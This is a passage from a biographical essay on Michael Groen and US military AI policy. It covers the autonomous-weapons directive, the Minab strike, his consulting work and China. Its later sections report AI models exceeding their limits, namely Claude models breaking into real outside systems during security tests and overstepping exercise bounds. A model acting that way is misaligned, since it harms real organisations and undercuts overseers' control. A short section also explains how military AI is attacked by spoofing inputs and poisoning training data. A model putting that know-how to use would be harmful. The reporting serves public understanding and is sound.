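The Pentagon issued a separate directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, after Groen had left. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It does not ban such weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The 2023 revision kept that phrase.

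Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, do not need this approval. Neither do certain operator-supervised defensive weapons that fire only at objects, such as the Aegis system on Navy ships when it shoots down incoming missiles.

The 2023 version is stricter in some ways. A weapon must now complete its attack within a set area as well as a set time, substantially modified weapons need new approval, and AI in weapons must follow the five principles. Scharre also points out that the Pentagon loosened the wording on testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended and now must "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

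The directive applies only to weapons, so it seems not to cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, unless that software is part of the weapon itself. If that is right, the Pentagon's most detailed rules on autonomy did not cover much of the work Groen wanted the JAIC to do. That work came under the five principles and the law of war.

Human Rights Watch called the revised directive inadequate. Officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the Pentagon has never explained what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. With senior approval, the armed forces could use autonomous weapons against people. The directive also allows exports under existing rules, which weakens Groen's contrast with China. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had needed the senior review, and in 2023 an official would not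 say whether that had changed. Human Rights Watch wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" or that target people, and to regulate all others.

The US government has continued to reject the word "control". The same official said the Pentagon had cut it from part of the directive for "technical accuracy", because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute at West Point. More than 70 countries supported a binding standard. The United States argues that the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the likely harm and take precautions. It adds that a fixed standard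 would hold back its forces against enemies who ignored it, and that no single standard could suit every weapon.

The last point is a good one, because a crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may have no time to approve each shot, while a munition circling over a city calls for much closer supervision. But a requirement for human judgment does little if people have no time to exercise it. The Lieber Institute's essay gives the example of Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to generate tens of thousands of potential human targets. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. By Groen's definition this was decision support, since a person made every final decision.

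The same question arose for the American military on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit a school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Bloomberg reported that the Maven targeting system had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose headline overstates that report. Palantir, which supplies Maven's software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released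 its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), so AI's role is still in dispute. Groen had left office in 2022. If the press accounts are right, decision support may still be the most valuable military use of AI, as he argued, but keeping a person in charge of the final decision is not enough when the data is out of date and nobody checks it. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

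### Spoofed algorithms and poisoned data

Data can also be wrong because an enemy has tampered with it. At the April 2021 press conference, a reporter said that the internet's designers had built it without security in mind, and asked how the Pentagon would avoid repeating the mistake with AI. Groen replied that protecting the system, including against people who might interfere with its algorithms or "spoof" them, was "certainly the top priority and probably our largest effort right now".

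An attacker spoofs an algorithm by changing its input, not the software itself. The Dakota Digital Academy gives the example of a sweater with a swirling, multicolored pattern that researchers designed to keep object-recognition software from detecting the wearer. The pattern works in controlled settings but generally fails in real ones. An army might try something similar with the paint on its vehicles.

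Data poisoning happens earlier, while the software is still learning. A model learns to recognize tanks from thousands of images that people have labeled. If an attacker slips in enough false examples, the model learns to make errors, and it may still pass ordinary tests if those errors appear only in the cases the attacker chose. According to *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems* (2021), a report by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggests that an agent could volunteer to label images or plant images on the web for developers to collect.

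Groen's plans for shared architecture made these threats more serious. If programs reused one another's training data, one poisoned dataset could affect many tools, and a commander might not notice that the resulting advice was bad. In October 2021 Groen said that "our networks are weapons" and that the department had to protect them accordingly, because everything it did with AI would depend on them.

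Groen did not promise complete protection, and told the April press conference that "we will never have a perfect system". Work wanted the Pentagon's own people to break into its databases and poison the data often, to find the weaknesses before an enemy did. The JAIC set up a team to probe AI systems for vulnerabilities, which Lohn praised.

The rest of the department did not necessarily share Groen's priority. In September 2021 Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, the Air Force's intelligence chief, said that no organization in her service was responsible for defending its algorithms once they were in use, according to FedScoop (2021). That gap was serious because the services, as Groen had said in June, led most of the work on AI for specific systems. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also reported her complaint that people assumed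 there was "no risk" once they had an algorithm and its training data.

Four years after Groen called protection the top priority, researchers still had little evidence of how well such attacks would work on a battlefield. They had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate an AI system if they controlled its input, and later work confirmed in theory that poisoning was a risk. But most tests took place in simulations or under tightly controlled physical conditions, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), which describes a military research program.

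## Advising companies and commenting on AI, 2022 to 2026

Groen moved into advisory work within four months of leaving the JAIC. On 16 September 2022 Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington advisory firm, announced that he was joining its national security technology practice as a senior adviser. The firm hired three other former officials with him, including a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (Cooper, 2022, *Michael Groen, Glenn Gerstell, Paul Kilbride Join Advisory Firm Beacon*).

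He took three more posts in 2023. In May he became a strategic adviser to Overwatch Imaging, which makes AI-enabled imaging systems for aircraft on defense and intelligence missions (Rees, *Overwatch Imaging Welcomes New Strategic Advisor*, 2023). In June he joined the advisory board of Academy Securities, an investment bank owned by disabled veterans, and its Geopolitical Intelligence Group, made up largely of retired admirals and generals. In November he joined the global advisory board of Adarga, a British company that sells Vantage, software that extracts information from large document collections and connects it for analysts. Adarga wanted his help expanding in the United States and with AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.

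Groen also works through GroenTech LLC. TheMilVet Podcast lists him as the firm's strategic adviser and as a founding partner of Global Frontier Advisors LP, but gives no starting date for either role.

Groen advises technology companies that stand to gain if armed forces buy more AI. Marine Corps Logistics Command's undated biography, *Michael Groen (LtGen, US Marine Corps, Ret.)*, describes him as helping "a range of technology companies" compete, but does not name them. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about his commentary, especially statements like the one in Adarga's own announcement that it was vital to work "in lockstep with private sector companies like Adarga". However, he was already pressing for faster adoption while in uniform, so he did not get that view from his clients.

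His ties to the professional intelligence associations look looser. INSA's profile of him and the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation's *Mike Groen* don't mention him holding office in either association. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, lists him among its experts. Small Wars Journal, which publishes on irregular warfare, has an author page for him, *Michael S. Groen*, with a one-sentence biography and no articles.

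### Generative AI in 2023

In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out, a reporter for Breaking Defense asked Groen and Jack Shanahan, his predecessor at the JAIC, whether the Pentagon should use such software. The article, *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*, begins with a test in which ChatGPT wrote a biography of each man. Groen thought his biography summarized his opinions on AI fairly well, but it got his birthplace, his college and the year he entered the service wrong.

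He suspected that the software had produced a credible blend of the many Marines named Michael on the internet. That is roughly how these errors arise. A language model uses statistical patterns in its training text to score the words that might come next, then picks one of the likelier ones, partly at random. It does not look up the facts, so when it has too little information about one officer, it may supply details typical of officers in general.

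Both men recommended experiments. Groen said practical use was "still years away" and that for now the department should rely on technology "that we know and that we trust and that we understand". He meant narrow AI, software built for a single job such as managing inventories, planning distribution or identifying threats. Once those tools and their data were in place, the Pentagon could add generative AI. He expected a great deal from it eventually, because people without technical training could question it in plain English and because it could draw conclusions across several specialties.

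This advice was cautious about a fashionable product, and it followed from his earlier argument that the foundations should come first. It also favored the kind of specialized tool sold by Overwatch Imaging, which he joined the following month.

### The January 2025 interview

Groen returned to these themes in The Cipher Brief's podcast *The Seismic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 21 January 2025. The following week the site published an edited text, *Expert Q&A*, whose introduction identifies him by his former post and mentions none of the companies he advises.

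He began by complaining that Americans were "still fixated on the large language models" and that coverage of the companies and personalities behind them had become "a soap opera". He said the armed forces had a "Vitamin I" (for imagination) deficiency and could not picture what AI would look like across a whole military or intelligence organization. He thought the people who would build such a system, and those who would depend on it, first had to picture it in detail, including what it would deliver to them and how they could adjust it.

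Federal auditors' 2022 findings only partly support this. The department had many AI projects, so it did not lack ideas for using the technology. But it had no complete list of them, which supports Groen's narrower point that nobody had an overall picture.

He was more worried about rivalry between the services. He joked that the Pentagon has five corners so that each service can back into one and protect its data and money from the others. He traced the habit to the services' history of each buying its own tanks, ships or aircraft. A service can buy a tank without consulting anyone, but software that combines information from several services works only if they all share their data. Groen's example was whether the Air Force would let the Marine Corps use its data for a particular algorithm. Events have borne him out, as the defense secretary was still having to press offices to hand over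 data a year later.

Groen's remedy was "reps and sets", gym slang for repeated exercise. He wanted the department to keep building small applications for real commands, as it had in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, until people had seen enough examples to think about the whole system. "We cannot fixate on policy and technology and culture," he said, although he had just described culture as the main obstacle and returned to it later in the interview. The two statements are compatible if he thought practice would change the culture faster than argument would. But data owners can still stop sharing their data after a successful demonstration, and the defense secretary's intervention suggests that years of experiments had not solved this problem.

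Finally, he argued that the work needed both military and technological expertise. Many people in the department, he said, assumed they could "call 1-800-SILICONVALLEY" and have someone code the answer. He thought this would fail because the software had to reflect how officers actually command troops, direct fire and fly aircraft. While in uniform, he had been "blown away" by specialists who could talk for days about aviation or logistics, and he thought such knowledge was what made AI work in a "dirty, dangerous, chaotic environment".

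A good example from his own career is the study of the unfinished highway in 2003, which needed Marines who knew what a road must bear to carry a division, as well as good sensors. The argument also conflicts with the simplest sales pitch of the companies he advises, though it suits his own business of explaining the military to technology firms.

### China's "good enough" technology

Asked about China, Groen said its universities were "cranking out AI expertise" and the country was able to understand the technology. But he expected it to have trouble using AI, which draws on information from many industries. In a closed society, he argued, people cannot move information or try new things quickly if they must keep checking whether a party official approves.

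His evidence was the Joint Sword exercises, in which Chinese forces practice operations against Taiwan. He thought they kept rehearsing the same movements because they could not think through a plan while carrying it out, and he said they lacked mature command and control, integrated fires and tactical resupply. The exercises are weak evidence for this, because any military would rehearse a landing as difficult as one on Taiwan, and China also holds the drills to intimidate the island. Groen had also just recommended repetition for the Americans, although he wanted them to practice on varied problems.

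He then warned against overconfidence. He said Americans spent a lot of time on whether China could make the most advanced chips, but Huawei dominated global telecommunications without them. China's technology "might be good enough", he said, and Americans should focus on that possibility.

Groen recorded the interview before the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day before the podcast came out. A week later its free assistant passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet fell. In its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, DeepSeek put the final training run at about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or roughly $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. Nvidia had made the H800 for China with slower links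 between chips to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers designed their model and training software around that limitation.

DeepSeek's example supports the warning about "good enough" technology, because the company had built a competitive model with hardware that the United States considered safe to sell. But OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had also taken OpenAI's data without permission, so its success may have owed something to American work.

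DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with the claim about a closed society. Its engineers were inventive, worked fast and published their methods and the model itself for anyone to download. But Groen had conceded that China could do the science, and a chatbot's success is little evidence of whether a Chinese general can get data from a rival command. Political control does affect what the models say. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. It also found them weaker overall, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity. The center has an interest in promoting American AI, but if its finding about party narratives is right, a Chinese intelligence officer who relied on such a model could get the party's version of events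 instead of an accurate one.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, and they were some months behind the strongest American systems. That gap matters little if a military takes years to put software into use, as Groen complained the U.S. military did. His warning has held up better than his reassurance, which is also hard to reconcile with his view in 2021 that China was better organized than the United States and passed new technology straight to its armed forces.

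### Recklessness and "its own will"

Groen told the same interviewer that American society still thought of AI as a "scary thing" that "has its own will, it's doing its own thing". He said this conversation had been useful while people were getting used to the technology, but "we have to be past that". His example was software that identifies objects in images. He was right about such software, because it labels a picture and does nothing else.

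By 2026 developers were giving AI models goals and letting them choose their own steps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also lacked the safeguards built into Anthropic's public versions, as is normal in such tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

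Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers intended. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. The company found no attempt to hide what they had done. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

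None of this requires a will in Groen's sense, which would mean having aims that nobody gave the system. The models were pursuing the aim the testers had set, but with too little regard for the damage they might do on the way. A courier who drives through a crowd to deliver a parcel on time is also following instructions, and he is still dangerous. At least in these cases, Groen was right that people should stop picturing a machine with secret ambitions, but the worry that AI might be "doing its own thing" turned out to be reasonable.

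This is harder to dismiss as a setup mistake because of a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic is assessing its own product in all these documents, though it agreed to give METR, an independent research group, wide access to investigate the first four incidents.

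The incidents also bear on Groen's idea of "reps and sets", that the military should learn by trying AI on real problems, because they too happened during trials. If an AI agent can act outside an exercise, the people running it have to check the exercise's boundaries before they start.

The Cipher Brief describes Groen as "ringing the alarm about AI" in the 2025 podcast, but his alarm in the published interview is about how slowly the United States is adopting the technology, not about the technology itself. He gives no view on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), humans losing control of AI, or catastrophic risk in that interview or the one with Breaking Defense, and none appears in the company announcements or the notes to his podcasts. His remark about "its own will" comes closest, but it is too brief to show what he thinks of those dangers, and his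 silence is not evidence that he dismisses them.

### Human judgment and values

In later podcast appearances, Groen focused on the people who use AI. In *Exploring Human-Machine Teaming with General Michael Groen*, produced by the security company Owl Cyber Defense, he discussed the cultural change and leadership that large organizations need to adopt AI. On TheMilVet Podcast, he argued that AI does not replace commanders but improves their judgment by making their decisions faster, clearer and more efficient.

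Speed and judgment can conflict, however. Groen had acknowledged part of the difficulty in January 2025, when he said that command and control would be "extraordinarily difficult" in a fight at the tempo AI makes possible. A commander who gets a clear recommendation sooner can use the time saved to check it or to strike more targets. His choice depends on his orders and on how many people are available to check the recommendation.

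Groen returned to the subject on 5 November 2026 on the War on the Rocks podcast with Gary Sampson, eight months after the strike on the school in Minab. By his and Sampson's summary, he drew on his time at the JAIC to talk about guiding new technology with human judgment and values. He also discussed the trust behind Mattis's decision to use the unfinished highway, and followed that theme through his own later work with the radio battalion and on Marine intelligence. In 2003 Mattis could question the people who had studied the road, and a commander who gets a recommendation from software needs some comparable way to find out what it is based on.
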